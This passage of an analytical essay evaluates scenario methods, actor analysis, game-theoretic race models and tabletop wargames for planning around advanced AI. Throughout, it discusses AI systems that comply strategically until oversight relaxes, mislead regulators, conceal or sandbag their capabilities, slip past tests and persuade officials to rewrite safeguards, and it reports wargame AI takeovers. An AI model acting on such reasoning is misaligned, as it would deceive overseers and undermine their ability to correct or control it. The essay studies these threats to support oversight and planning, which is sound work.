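If the values are −2 and +2 instead, and covert conduct goes unseen, two scenarios are still consistent, but the AI systems act covertly in both. One has light oversight and intense competition, as before. The other has strict oversight and restrained competition, and the regulator could not tell it apart from success. If the values are −1 and +1, compliant and covert conduct tie under strict oversight and restrained competition, so both versions of that scenario are consistent.

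Any scenario method depends on judgements like this one. A cross-impact matrix at least records the judgement in a specific cell, so another expert can change it and rerun the calculation. Homer-Dixon and colleagues plan to publish their matrix with a justification for every score, partly to allow this. For AI systems, it would make sense to start with the cells where experts disagree about the sign, because changing a score from +2 to +1 has no effect in the oversight example.

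### Reading the descriptors as players

The consistency test resembles the test for a Nash equilibrium in game theory. In a Nash equilibrium, no party can do better by changing its choice alone. The equilibrium is pure if no party chooses at random. *Cross-Impact Bilanzanalyse (CIB)*, a method sheet from the German energy research project ENavi, lists Weimer-Jehle as its contact and describes the balance calculation as optimisation in the sense of a Nash equilibrium.

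Each descriptor corresponds to a player, its states to the player's options, and each score to the payoff from an option given what one other player is doing. The player's total payoff is the sum of these scores over all the other players. In the unseen covert future, if only the regulator switched to strict oversight, its payoff would fall from +3 to −3. If only the companies held back, theirs would fall from +2 to −2, as would the AI systems' payoff if only they became compliant. A consistent scenario is therefore a pure Nash equilibrium of a game in which each player's payoff is a sum of pairwise scores.

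The scores are expert judgements about influence, so their sums show which way each descriptor is leaning within one scenario, not how much anyone likes that scenario. If the sums were preferences, the regulator would be better off with AI systems secretly gathering power, since its sum is +3 in the covert future and +1 in the compliant one. The AI systems would prefer strict oversight, by +3 to +2. Neither conclusion follows, because an expert can add the same number to every score in a group, which changes these totals but leaves the consistent scenarios as they were. Many descriptors, such as the burden of disease in the Cascade model, have no preferences anyway.

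The method also cannot represent private information. A game can include an AI system that acts on knowledge of its own aims while the regulator acts on a mistaken belief about them. With the matrix, the analyst can only decide in advance whether covert conduct is visible and adjust the scores to match.

The players in a cross-impact balance also lack foresight, because conduct responds only to the present state of the other descriptors. Compliant conduct by an AI system makes light oversight more likely, and light oversight favours covert conduct. A system that understood this could comply for years in the hope that the regulator would relax, then act covertly. The analysis would not distinguish such a system from an honest one while it was complying.

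A cross-impact matrix also leaves out bargaining. If the regulator and the companies changed together, they could leave the unseen covert future, because strict oversight and restrained competition would support each other and the AI systems would then become compliant. But neither has reason to change first. A treaty or a conditional promise might solve this problem, but the matrix can't represent either. Some game models of the race to advanced AI include agreements and hidden information, but they usually cover far fewer parties and issues than a cross-impact matrix can.

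Sometimes a pure equilibrium does not exist. Suppose testers can examine either a model's code or its use of money, and a covert system misbehaves in whichever area they are not examining. When the testers switch to that area, the system moves to the other, so no combination is consistent and the adjustments repeat in a cycle. Weimer-Jehle shows that this is the usual result when each factor's influence on another is the exact opposite of the other's influence on it. A game theorist would advise the testers to choose at random, as ticket inspectors do. An analyst who read only the list of consistent scenarios would find it empty and might conclude that the scores were wrong.

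### Scores from a simulated panel

Experts take a long time to fill in a large matrix. In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, Ross and Ross (2026) used an AI model to supply the scores instead, for a study of Germany's energy transition to 2050. Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview played all five experts, in fields such as climate policy and power grids. Ross and Ross instructed the simulated experts to argue, record any dissent and then agree on a result. The panel chose 15 descriptors with three states each, which gives more than 14 million combinations and requires 1,890 scores.

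The panel also gave each score a confidence level from 1 to 5. Ross and Ross ran 10,000 simulations in which the scores varied at random around the panel's figures, more widely where confidence was low. A second panel, in which the model played ten stakeholders, then chose one of four candidate paths. The chosen path moves towards net-zero emissions, but the panel's instructions had told it to prefer such paths.

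The work takes days instead of months, and anyone can inspect the transcripts, which run to more than 250,000 words. That would greatly help a small ministry that could never assemble such a panel. But Ross and Ross did not compare the scores with those of human experts, and five characters played by one model do not provide five independent opinions, because a mistaken belief in the model can appear in all of them even when they disagree strongly. Ross and Ross mention that different models could play the experts, which would help if the models made different mistakes.

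The random variation does not solve this, because it is centred on the panel's figures. In the oversight example, four scores determine how AI systems behave when oversight is strict and competition restrained. Suppose the panel supplied those four scores and gave each the lowest confidence level. With the spread that Ross and Ross use for the first year and normally distributed errors, covert conduct would be favoured in only about 2% of draws. If the panel had the sign wrong, the simulation would therefore make a wrong answer look robust.

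When the subject is AI, the model is assessing systems like itself. It must judge whether strict oversight makes AI systems compliant or only careful not to get caught, and its training may have taught it to answer that question reassuringly. A model with its own aims would also have a reason to favour +2, since that score makes oversight look effective. In either case, the transcript could contain the same sensible arguments an honest, well-informed model would give. The German energy study mostly avoids this problem because the model has no obvious stake in hydrogen.

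A planner could still use a simulated panel for most of the scores. In a matrix of 15 descriptors with three states each, if only one descriptor concerns the conduct of AI systems, 252 of the 1,890 scores involve it. Ross and Ross allow people to step in at any stage, so human experts could supply those 252 scores. At a minute each, this would take a little over four hours. The experts would not be neutral either, since many of the people who know most about AI systems work for the companies that sell them, but a planner can find out who employs each expert and ask others as well.

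## Can methods for mapping human stakeholders include an AI system?

A cross-impact balance treats a regulator the same way as the climate, but actor analysis deals only with parties. The main French version of actor analysis is Michel Godet's MACTOR (Matrix of Alliances and Conflicts: Tactics, Objectives and Recommendations).

### How MACTOR works

Arcade and colleagues illustrate the method with air travel in Paris, as analysts in 1978 saw it when looking ahead to 1990. The published example has six actors: aircraft manufacturers, scheduled airlines, charter airlines, the state, the airport authority and associations of local residents. Real studies usually need 10 to 20 actors, and analysts have to decide early whether to treat the airlines, for example, as one actor or several.

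The analysts first write down each actor's aims and its means of acting on the others. They then identify the issues on which the actors will clash and turn them into specific objectives, such as stricter noise standards. In an actor-by-objective matrix, they give each actor +1 for supporting an objective, −1 for opposing it and 0 for indifference. The scheduled and charter airlines took the same side on two objectives, including noise, and opposite sides on two others, including who should get the rights to fly each route.

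Actors care more about some objectives than others, so the analysts replace these marks with scores from −4 to +4. For each pair of actors, they average the absolute values of the two scores on each objective where the actors agree, then add up the averages. They do the same for the objectives where the actors disagree. They then draw one map of agreement and one of conflict, with thicker lines between pairs that have higher totals.

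An ally is of little use if it has no power, so a second matrix scores each actor's direct influence on each of the others from 0 (none) to 4 (very strong). An actor can also work through an intermediary. The formula for total influence is

total(i on j) = direct(i on j) + Σₖ min[direct(i on k), direct(k on j)]

Each route through an intermediary k counts only as much as the weaker of its two links. In the Paris example, the residents' associations came second in total influence because they influenced the state, which influenced everyone.

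Finally, the analysts give each actor a power weight, which rises with its influence on others and falls with its dependence on them. The average weight is 1. The state had the highest at 1.38 and the charter airlines the lowest at 0.45. Multiplying each actor's positions by its weight changed the advice to the airport authority. The authority's interests were close to those of the charter airlines, but these airlines were so weak that the authority would do better to rely on the scheduled airlines to put pressure on the state.

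Arcade and colleagues report that by late 1989 an aviation magazine was describing Europe's charter companies as close to failing. This is weak support for the method, since they chose the example with hindsight and redrew its table of strategies from memory. They explain that nearly all recent studies are confidential because an actor that reveals its questions gives away part of its strategy.

### Where the scores come from

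*Data gathering for actor analyses* (Rees and MacDonell, 2017), which applied MACTOR to the planning of New Zealand's health workforce, does describe its data. Rees and MacDonell invited 51 representatives of organisations such as hospitals, universities, regulators and patient groups, and 34 were interviewed for up to an hour each. The interviewers asked what each organisation wanted, how strongly it felt about each objective, and how much influence it had over the other organisations.

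Rees and MacDonell sorted the organisations into seven actors and combined the answers within each. They used the majority position to determine whether an actor was for or against an objective, and usually the median to determine how strongly. Members of the same group disagreed about whether they were for or against an objective in only 12 of 224 cases. Rees and MacDonell resolved these by going back to what respondents had said, and found that some liked an objective but disliked the process of reaching it. If a disagreement had persisted, their rule was to reconsider whether those organisations belonged in the same group.

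Even in this exercise, one actor declined to take part because of confidentiality, and an outside expert supplemented the data on another. Rees and MacDonell did not publish the resulting maps. Their work therefore shows that analysts can collect such data from busy and sometimes hostile organisations, but not that the maps improved anyone's plans. They list only ten earlier studies in peer-reviewed journals, most of which relied on experts or workshops.

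### A developer, a state and an AI system

An invented case can show what happens when one actor is an AI system. D is an AI developer, S is the state that regulates it, and X is the AI system that does most of D's research. S has strong legal powers over D but no direct means of acting on X.

| Influence of | On D: direct, total | On S: direct, total | On X: direct, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |
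| S | 3, 3 | | 0, 3 |
| X | 2, 2 | 0, 1 | |

The state's total influence on the AI system is 0 + min(3, 3) = 3, all of it through the developer. If the developer's hold on the system falls from 3 to 1, perhaps because its managers no longer understand the research, the state's influence also falls to 1, even though the state's own powers are unchanged. The state may not notice this loss.

Even the 3 may be too high, because the formula assumes that the developer passes on whatever pressure it receives. A company can comply on paper without changing what the system does. The residents of Paris faced a similar risk with the state, but they could hear whether the planes had become quieter.

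The next step is to add two objectives, the sixty-day testing rule and giving the AI system control of more of the company's computers. X has two possible goal profiles. In one it wants more computing power, and in the other it puts users' welfare ahead of the company's profits.

| Actor | Sixty days of outside testing | More computers under X's control |
|---|---|---|
| D | −2 | +3 |
| S | +4 | −2 |
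| X, if it wants computing power | −2 | +4 |
| X, if it puts users first | +3 | +1 |

The system that wants computing power opposes the rule because a quick release brings in money for more machines. The one that puts users first supports testing, and would like a few more computers to serve them better. MACTOR's arithmetic gives these totals:

| Pair | If X wants computing power | If X puts users first |
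|---|---|---|
| X and D | Agreement 5.5, conflict 0 | Agreement 2, conflict 2.5 |
| X and S | Agreement 0, conflict 6 | Agreement 3.5, conflict 1.5 |
| D and S | Agreement 0, conflict 5.5 | Agreement 0, conflict 5.5 |

The first profile makes the developer and its system natural allies against the state, while the second makes the system the state's best ally, even though it belongs to the company the state is trying to regulate. Arcade and colleagues would expect such a system to choose a side, because they think an actor cannot coherently fight a party on one issue and count on its support on another. A system that runs as many copies might not have to choose, since some copies could help the testers while others asked the managers for machines.

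A simplified power weight is the influence an actor exerts divided by the sum of the influence it exerts and receives, scaled so that the weights average 1. X starts with a weight of 0.65, compared with 0.87 for the developer and 1.47 for the state. When the developer's hold weakens, X's weight rises to 1.16 because it depends less on others, even though it has gained no influence over anyone. If X wants computing power, the weighted balance in favour of testing falls from 2.8 to 1.7, and the balance in favour of giving it more computers rises from 2.3 to 3.7.

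The scores aren't precise enough to justify these decimals, since nobody can say that an influence of 4 is exactly twice an influence of 2. Arcade and colleagues admit that a different scale could change the results. The direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

### What the matrices cannot record

The row of scores for X would be very hard to fill in honestly. Rees and MacDonell got candid answers partly by promising confidentiality. A developer could make the same promise to an AI system, but it would work only if the system believed that nobody would use its answers to retrain it. Identical answers from many copies would add little, but under Rees and MacDonell's rule, lasting disagreement among copies would be a reason to split them into separate actors.

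Instead of interviewing the system, planners could give it many tasks in which the testing rule helps or harms different parties, and score its position from what it does. The experiments on OpenAI's o3 worked in roughly this way, although they also showed that a model's behavior depends on who it thinks is grading. Planners would therefore need to record what the system believed at the time alongside its score.

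The objectives may also change, because the developer can retrain the system. In MACTOR, an influence of 3 means that D can do a lot to help or hinder what X wants, but not that D can change what X wants. If D discovers that its system sides with the state on testing, D can try to train that preference away and turn +3 into −2. The alliance between X and S would then disappear without either having changed its mind in the ordinary sense. Analysts could list retraining among D's means of action, but the calculation would still treat the two matrices as independent.

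Influence can also grow within the planning period. Arcade and colleagues deal with shifts in power at the last stage of the method, when analysts turn them into questions for the scenarios. That is reasonable for an airport authority, whose legal powers might change once or twice in a decade. An AI system could gain access to new machines in an afternoon, so the analysts would need several dated influence matrices, or at least one for each level of access the developer might grant.

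### Repeating the analysis for each goal profile

One fix is to run the whole analysis once for each set of aims the system might have. The state's planners would then need ten pairs of maps, one for each combination of the five profiles (including loyalty to the developer) in the earlier table of AI goals and two levels of the developer's hold over the system. The software makes this easy, but Rees and MacDonell warn that MACTOR already tends to overwhelm its users with diagrams.

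The repair works well for conclusions that do not depend on X's goals. The influence matrix is the same for all five profiles, so the state's reliance on the developer appears in every run. If the state acquired a direct influence of 2, such as the authority to disconnect the system's machines, its total would rise from 3 to 5. More importantly, its total would be 3 instead of 1 if the developer's hold weakened. A planner can recommend giving the state such influence without knowing the system's goals.

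Drawing a separate map for each profile of an AI system works less well when the best policy differs between profiles. Suppose the state could give the system, X, a confidential channel for reporting problems at the company. If X puts users first, the channel brings a benefit of 10. If X wants computing power, it uses the channel to mislead the regulator, causing a harm of 20. Opening the channel is the better policy on the first map but not on the second, and the state has to make a single decision. Here it should open the channel only if it thinks the chance that X puts users first is above two-thirds, and the maps provide no way to estimate that chance.

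Each run also assumes that everybody knows which profile is true. A system that wants computing power might publicly support outside testing to win the state's trust. The map for the profile that puts users first would then describe the parties' behavior quite accurately but be wrong about what happens next.

*Friend or Foe* (2025) analyses this sort of problem with a mathematical model in which a designer has to rely on an AI system that may be aligned or adversarial. In one case, the adversarial system's best move is to report that useful evidence is uninformative, so the designer never uses a treatment that would have helped. A state that prepares only for dramatic lies over its confidential channel could miss a system that causes harm by playing down what it knows.

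### Root's games between two states

Arcade and colleagues thought that actor analysis should draw on game theory, which can represent mistaken beliefs, but they did not pursue this rigorously in MACTOR. They advised anyone developing such tools to keep them simple enough for users to understand.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), from RAND, is the most direct recent attempt to apply game theory to the long-range future of AI. It models the race to AGI as a series of games between two players, the United States and China. The first is a prisoner's dilemma played once. Economic growth is highest if both states cooperate, but each does better by choosing sabotage whatever the other does, so both choose it.

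Root then makes the game more realistic in stages. AGI may produce "wonder weapons" that upset the military balance, the states may face each other repeatedly, and one may strike first. Each addition strengthens the incentive to compete and makes the situation less stable. The last version adds risks that build up over time, including misuse, misalignment and the spread of dangerous systems, which could give both states a reason to cooperate on keeping AGI from spreading. Sabotage is the unwanted outcome of Root's first game, but Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of deterrence in which the prospect of it helps to keep the peace, because any state that tries to dominate through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project.

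In Root's games, AI is the prize that states compete for, a source of new weapons and one of the dangers they share, but never a player. Misalignment makes racing riskier, just as a higher chance of earthquakes would make it riskier to build on a fault line.

### What changes if the prize can make a move

Another RAND model makes it possible to see what this leaves out. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, also have two countries as players. Each chooses between a cautious and a fast path to AGI. The country that gets there first receives A and the other receives a smaller amount B. If either takes the fast path, both pay a cost c, which covers misuse, loss of control and conflict between the great powers. A cautious country facing a fast one has a chance x, below one half, of arriving first. Racing is the dominant choice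 when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

With invented values of A = 100, B = 40 and x = 0.3, the left side is 12. The table gives one country's expected payoff for a low and a high cost.

| Its own path | The other country's path | If c = 5 | If c = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Cautious | 70 | 70 |
| Fast | Cautious | 77 | 62 |
| Cautious | Fast | 53 | 38 |
| Fast | Fast | 65 | 50 |

When the cost is 5, each country does better on the fast path whatever the other does, so both take it and get 65 instead of 70. When the cost is 20, neither gains by abandoning caution as long as the other stays cautious. Both would still race if each expected the other to, so Abraham and colleagues stress the need for ways to verify what the other side is doing.

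Suppose that the AI systems doing the research want the race to continue, perhaps because it brings them more computers. The true cost is 20, but much of each government's evidence about it comes from tests and reports that these systems helped write. If they persuade both governments that the cost is 5, both countries take the fast path and end up with 50 instead of 70. The systems would not need weapons or control of a government to do this. Abraham and colleagues assume that the two countries have the same information and interpret it the same way. They suggest dropping both assumptions in later work, but only to let the countries differ from each other.

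The same thing can happen with timing. In a second version of the model, AGI may or may not arrive in each round, and the countries earn interim returns from ordinary progress while they wait. If countries commit to one path from the start, caution is stable when

[(1 − p) ÷ p] × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F

Here p is the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round, C is the interim return when both countries are cautious, and F is the return to a country that takes the fast path alone. With c = 5, C has to exceed F by only about 0.8 if p is 90%, but by 7 if p is 50%. AI systems that do much of the research can change p, and they also influence governments' estimates of it.

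Other models of the race reach different conclusions with the same players. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that states may race even when they expect to lose by it, and argues that voluntary pauses are unlikely to help because they don't change the payoffs. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. In the table, restraint makes sense if both governments put the cost above 12 and trust each other to act on it. The dispute is therefore largely about how dangerous AI is, and a planner can't settle it by choosing a better game.

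### Games in which the AI is a player

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (January 2026) treats an AI system as a player. In its model, human authorities either trust an AGI or try to shut it down, and the AGI either cooperates or fights. If the AGI would do at least as well by fighting as by cooperating, there is no stable peace, because people expect betrayal and try to shut it down first. If it would do worse by fighting, peace is possible, but so is a conflict that both sides start out of fear. Applying the model requires knowing what the AGI stands to gain, which a planner usually cannot find out.

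*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) includes a game in which chance determines whether an AI system is highly capable and whether it is misaligned, and people do not know the result. The system can display its ability honestly or hide it, and people then decide whether to keep running it. If they halt it, everyone receives a payoff of zero.

Suppose that in this game a capable system is worth 10 to people if it is aligned and −40 if it is not, and that 30% of systems are misaligned. The average is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5, so people halt any system they know to be highly capable. Continuing to run is worth 10 to the system itself. Hiding its ability reduces this value by 1 whether or not it works, and it fails a fifth of the time. Hiding is therefore worth 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7 to the system, compared with zero for honesty, so it hides. An aligned system that cares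 about people has even more reason to hide, because people also lose the 10 it is worth to them when they halt it.

People may keep running systems that look weak even though they know that this may be going on. If 60% of these systems really are weak, and each of those is worth 5, continuing is worth 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 0.8 × 5 = 1.4 on average.

In this game, a planner would therefore be wrong to treat concealment as proof of bad intentions, because halting every capable system gives good and bad ones the same reason to hide their ability. If systems that showed their ability could keep running under restrictions, and this was worth 8 to them, those that care only about running would do better by being honest. MACTOR could not have produced this suggestion because it does not represent what people think a system can do.

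The game leaves out the developer and gives its AI systems only very simple aims. A system that wants successors with its own dispositions, for example, might readily accept restrictions on itself if it could still influence the next model. Planners could first use MACTOR to identify which parties and relationships matter, then build a small game around the one relationship where hidden information could change the decision.

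Any offer to let honest systems keep running also has to be believable. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that current AI development lacks the conditions for stable cooperation. Even developers cannot see what their systems value, and the systems have no reason to think that people are looking after their welfare and no recourse if people break an agreement. In the example of D, S and X, the state could promise that the system would keep running, but it would have to bind the developer by law to keep that promise, because it has no other way to reach the system.

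## What changes when someone plays the AI in a tabletop exercise?

Players in a tabletop exercise can try things the designer never thought of, whereas a game on paper limits each party to a few moves chosen by the analyst. Three exercises about advanced AI are useful to compare because their designers gave the AI systems very different roles. Researchers in Oxford and Cambridge created Intelligence Rising, RAND runs Robot Insurgency, and the AI Futures Project runs an exercise in which a player acts for the AI systems.

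| | Intelligence Rising | Robot Insurgency | AI Futures Project's exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| What AI is | A technology that teams develop | An attacker whose motives nobody knows | A party with goals |
| What settles its conduct | Dice and the facilitator's judgement | A script | A player's choices |
| People in a session | Usually 8 to 12 | 10 to 16 | About a dozen in one session |
| Time | Between four and five hours on average | Two hours | Six hours or more |
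| Public record | The facilitators' review of 43 games | RAND's report on four runs | Accounts by individual players |

### A technology that ends in a dice roll

The earliest sessions of what became Intelligence Rising, from 2017, had almost no rules. Players chose their own roles and the facilitator decided what happened. One game's story ended in 2035 with a report that AGI existed and that sources' confidence in its safety ranged from 25% to 75%. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes the more structured game that followed. It had eight roles: a president and a defence chief for both the United States and China, and a chief executive and a head of AI research for both Alphabet and Tencent. The game represented AI as a chart of technologies, in which progress on earlier ones unlocked later ones.

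*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games of a later version, played over almost 200 hours between September 2020 and July 2024. Teams represent two governments and two companies, and each turn covers two years. The teams negotiate, then each commits to two policies and divides its research effort among projects before it learns what the others have chosen. A team may keep either decision secret. The facilitator works out the results, often with dice.

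The highest of the game's four technology levels is "radically transformative AI", which would change daily life as much as farming or the steam engine did. It can take the form of AGI, which the designers define for the game as "an agentic goal-driven system". By that definition the players may be building an actor with goals, but in play it remains a product. When a team deploys its system, a dice roll determines whether the system is safe, and the facilitator narrates the ending. If several teams deploy, each rolls separately, and one unsafe system spoils the ending for everyone. If each system had an 80% chance of being safe (an invented figure), three teams deploying would have a 51% chance of a good ending (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

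The dice suit a game about racing because they show how the danger grows with the number of racers. But play stops at about the point where an AI system would begin to act for itself, so players never bargain with it, watch it behave well for months while it waits for more access, or get the chance to catch it and respond.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues defend the short list of parties by pointing to early trials with other teams. Teams that neither did advanced AI research nor governed it had few options and hardly affected the outcome. By that standard, an AI system that did most of a company's research would easily qualify as a party.

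### What players did in 43 games

Most of the recurring patterns concern the race. Companies told governments that safety was important but often neglected it in their own work until the end. American companies tended to side with Washington, sometimes in return for favourable regulation, while the Chinese company and government acted almost as one team. Players very often stole model weights or research secrets. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from deploying. The facilitators write that running the games has made them much more worried about such a war.

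Teams rarely agreed to slow down or to develop the final technology jointly, and when they did, cheating was common. The facilitator asked each party in secret whether it was complying, and usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity was not.

No team delayed deploying its final system because of an immediate safety concern, although the facilitator offered that choice in almost every game. The game's time limit may explain this better than ignorance about AI, since at least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked on AI or were training to do so. On the last turn, a team that waits gains nothing, while a team that deploys might win, and the players don't have to live with the result as a real company would. Games often went better when players paused earlier, before anyone could build the final system, though Gruetzemacher and colleagues suspect that this is less realistic.

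Some of the patterns come partly from the rules. The designers set up the game so that companies would get ahead of governments unless governments regulated early or invested in foresight, and then observed that governments usually reacted late. This result gives some indication of how hard players found it to avoid the default outcome, but little evidence about real governments.

The three facilitators filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. They also helped design the game and wrote the study with one colleague, drawing on memory as well as the forms. They disclose all this. Their list is best read as things that experienced observers saw happen more than once, but it doesn't reliably show how often.

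### An attacker that nobody plays

RAND's Day After exercises place participants in the middle of a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes one of them, Robot Insurgency, in which participants act as the senior officials who advise the American president on national security. In the first turn, a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. By the second turn, a week later, investigators have traced the attack to AI agents that no one controls, which have spread through computer systems worldwide and are taking over factories.

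RAND ran the exercise four times in 2025. Current or former American officials took 17 of the 50 places, 11 of them in the last session, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere took the rest.

In every session, the participants' advice depended on who they thought had attacked. If it was China, they saw an act of war and wanted to move forces to deter or pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If it was uncontrolled AI agents, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks before the agents spread further. A government can hardly do both, because China is unlikely to open its networks to American engineers while an American fleet is approaching.

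Invented figures can show what it is worth to know the culprit. The table scores the damage from each response, from 0 to 100.

| Response | If China attacked | If uncontrolled AI agents attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate with China | 100 | 20 |
| Mobilise against China | 30 | 90 |
| Only protect networks for now | 50 | 50 |

If *p* is the chance that China did it, the expected damage is 20 + 80*p* from cooperating and 90 − 60*p* from mobilising. Cooperating is best when *p* is below 37.5%, and mobilising is best when it is above about 67%. In between, the best choice is to protect the officials' networks and wait. At 50%, the expected damage from waiting is 50 points, but officials who knew whether China did it would suffer only 25 on average. Participants reached a similar view without the arithmetic. They asked for a much faster way to trace AI-enabled attacks, and in the meantime favoured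 steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

The AI agents in this exercise follow a script, so the second turn brings the same news whatever the participants recommended in the first. If someone played the agents instead, that player would want to keep the United States and China from cooperating, and could route the attack through Chinese military computers or leave Chinese phrases in the code. If this raised the officials' estimate from 20% to 70%, they would switch from cooperating to mobilising, and the damage would rise from 20 to 90. Investigators tracing the attack would then face an opponent who reads their methods. Better forensic tools would still help, but the officials would also need to ask who benefits from each piece of evidence.

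The missing motives also caused problems for the participants, who could not tell whether there was anything to negotiate about. They wanted a psychological analysis of the agents and a way to communicate with them, but nobody in the room could provide either. They discussed counterattacks that ranged from cutting off one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area.

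Leaving out the motives is still a reasonable choice for a two-hour session with busy officials. RAND mainly wanted to find out what a government would wish it had prepared, and the participants produced a useful list, including backup systems for food and finance and a private channel to Beijing for this kind of emergency. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, report on sessions that used the same method in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members.

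### A player who acts for the AI

The AI Futures Project built its exercise around the same premise as AI 2027, its written scenario about AI systems that speed up AI research. *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame* briefly describes the exercise and mentions roles such as the American president, China and the head of a leading AI company, but gives few of the rules. Most of the public detail comes from players.

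Steven Adler, an AI researcher, played the AI in one session. About a dozen people took part. One played a president, another a chief of staff, and one man represented everyone working on AI safety. Each 30-minute round represented a few months, and the AI became more capable as the game went on. Adler began by rolling dice to determine the AI's values. The AI he rolled was not evil, but it would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity whenever the two conflicted.

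Adler's roll determined only the AI system's goals, and the rest of the session depended on what he and the others did about them. In Intelligence Rising, by contrast, the dice determine whether the system is safe, and the game then ends.

Another player has described two sessions with opposite results. In the first, the American government was unusually competent and worried about AI, and it led an international agreement to pause development for as long as possible. The humans won easily. In the second, China was the unusually competent and worried government, and everyone else behaved much as the players expected them to in real life. The AI systems won that session easily.

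The player explains this mostly by bargaining power. When the United States proposed a pause, its alternative was to keep racing while ahead and accept some risk of an AI takeover, so China welcomed almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. When China proposed the pause, it had much less computing power and nothing to offer a front-runner that was not worried about a takeover. The session also began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left little time for pressure to work. Another participant thought China could have pushed harder and earlier.

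In the second session, the AI wanted power but observed some ethical limits. It passed the American companies' tests, which looked mainly for flagrant misconduct that it would not have committed anyway. It gained ground by persuasion. Once the systems were good enough, every important person needed an AI adviser, and the advisers exploited any quarrel between people. Persuasion could also undo a safeguard, because a system that faithfully follows its developer's written rules becomes dangerous if it can talk people into rewriting them.

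The player acting for the AI also had to decide how many separate parties the AI systems formed. Copies with different instructions often conflicted. During a power struggle inside one company, who physically controlled the computers and wrote the instructions mattered a great deal. According to one participant, the game allowed for thousands or millions of AI factions, but the five largest held about 90% of the computing power, money and access to powerful people. The systems in the leading company's data centres had nearly identical instructions and at one point made up just over half of all the AI in the world.

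The two results can't serve as a test of pauses, or of American against Chinese leadership, because the sessions differed in who wanted the pause and may also have differed in what the AI wanted, how well people played and how the facilitator ruled. The results also come from one person's account of two afternoons. The reasons behind them are more useful than the results themselves, because a planner can check each reason separately. For example, a planner could ask what a worried government without the best chips could offer a leader who is not worried.

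Two more anecdotes show that players can invent behaviour a designer might not have written down. In one session, all the AI systems were misaligned, and they declined to build more capable successors because they did not expect to control them. In another, which the teller heard about second-hand, a Western AI system was secretly aligned. Whenever its government tried to find out what it could do, it announced that it was deliberately underperforming. The other Western players were horrified and assumed the worst. After the game, its player explained that the aim had been a smooth transition. An aligned system also had reason to hold back in the game-theory model of hidden ability, but the analyst had to include that option in the model beforehand.

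An AI seat does not help much if players don't know what it represents. *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*, an essay by a game designer, describes a test of The Endgame in which three of about 40 players formed a team called "The AI". Some players could not tell whether this team was a superintelligence with its own will or a group of people misusing powerful models. A government would respond very differently to an AI acting independently than to people using AI as a tool. Designers can also easily leave the seat out. *AGI animals wargame* describes a version of the AI Futures Project's exercise adapted for animal advocates, and it lists roles for governments, AI companies, farming companies, funders and the media, but none for an AI system.

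### Playing something cleverer than oneself

Adler admits that a real superintelligence would probably have had better plans than any of his. If the humans win, it may simply be because the person playing the AI missed a move.

A win for the AI is harder to dismiss when a person plays it. If someone with half an hour to think can find a way to take over, a more capable system presumably could too. The exercise is better at finding weaknesses than at ruling them out, since a loss for the AI shows only that this player failed.

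The comparison fails where the AI needs abilities that its player lacks. A burglar has to open an actual window, but the player cannot actually out-argue a minister, so the facilitator has to rule that the minister gives in. The AI relied heavily on persuasion in the session it won, and the player who described that session was unsure that real systems would be so persuasive. Another participant in the exercise wanted a world that responded accurately to creative strategies, and felt that the game master had time only for quick rulings. Planners should therefore record the rulings on which each AI victory depended. A result deserves more attention if the AI would still have won with half of its persuasion attempts failing.

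Designers can also have several people play the AI together. *The Treacherous Turn is finished* describes a role-playing game that reverses the usual arrangement, with all the players jointly acting as one misaligned system while the game master plays the humans. A reader of the megagame essay suggested letting an online crowd play the AI, because a crowd can do more at once than the people in the room. Both approaches give the AI more ideas and speed, but not knowledge that no human has. The objection therefore remains strong for the last rounds of a session and matters less in the early ones, when the system is still near human ability.

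### Whoever sets the goals shapes the result

A designer who gives the AI hostile goals will see more takeovers than one who gives it friendly goals. Using dice does not remove this influence, because someone has to decide which outcomes the rolls can produce.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the AI takes over in 80% of sessions when its goals conflict with people's and in 10% when they do not. If the dice produce conflicting goals 30% of the time, takeovers happen in 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 10% = 31% of sessions. If the dice produce them 70% of the time, takeovers happen in 59%. The overall rate therefore mostly reflects the opinion about alignment that the designer built into the dice. The 80% and 10% rates do not depend on that opinion, so those are the figures to report.

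Drawing the goals at random is still useful because the other players do not know the result. If everyone knew that the AI was hostile, the sensible move would be to switch it off in the first round. When the draw is hidden, players have to decide how far to trust a system whose good behaviour could have several explanations, as a real government would. Designers could make such sessions easier to compare by publishing the list of possible goals and revealing the draw afterwards. They could also repeat a session with the same goal but a different policy. For instance, the regulator with the sixty-day testing rule could run two sessions in which the AI's goal is to shape its successors, and impose the rule in only one.

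The designers of the other two exercises also made a choice about goals. The AI agents in Robot Insurgency have no stated motives but always attack. In Intelligence Rising, the odds on the final roll serve the same purpose as a list of goals but leave less to argue about.

### Playing to the room

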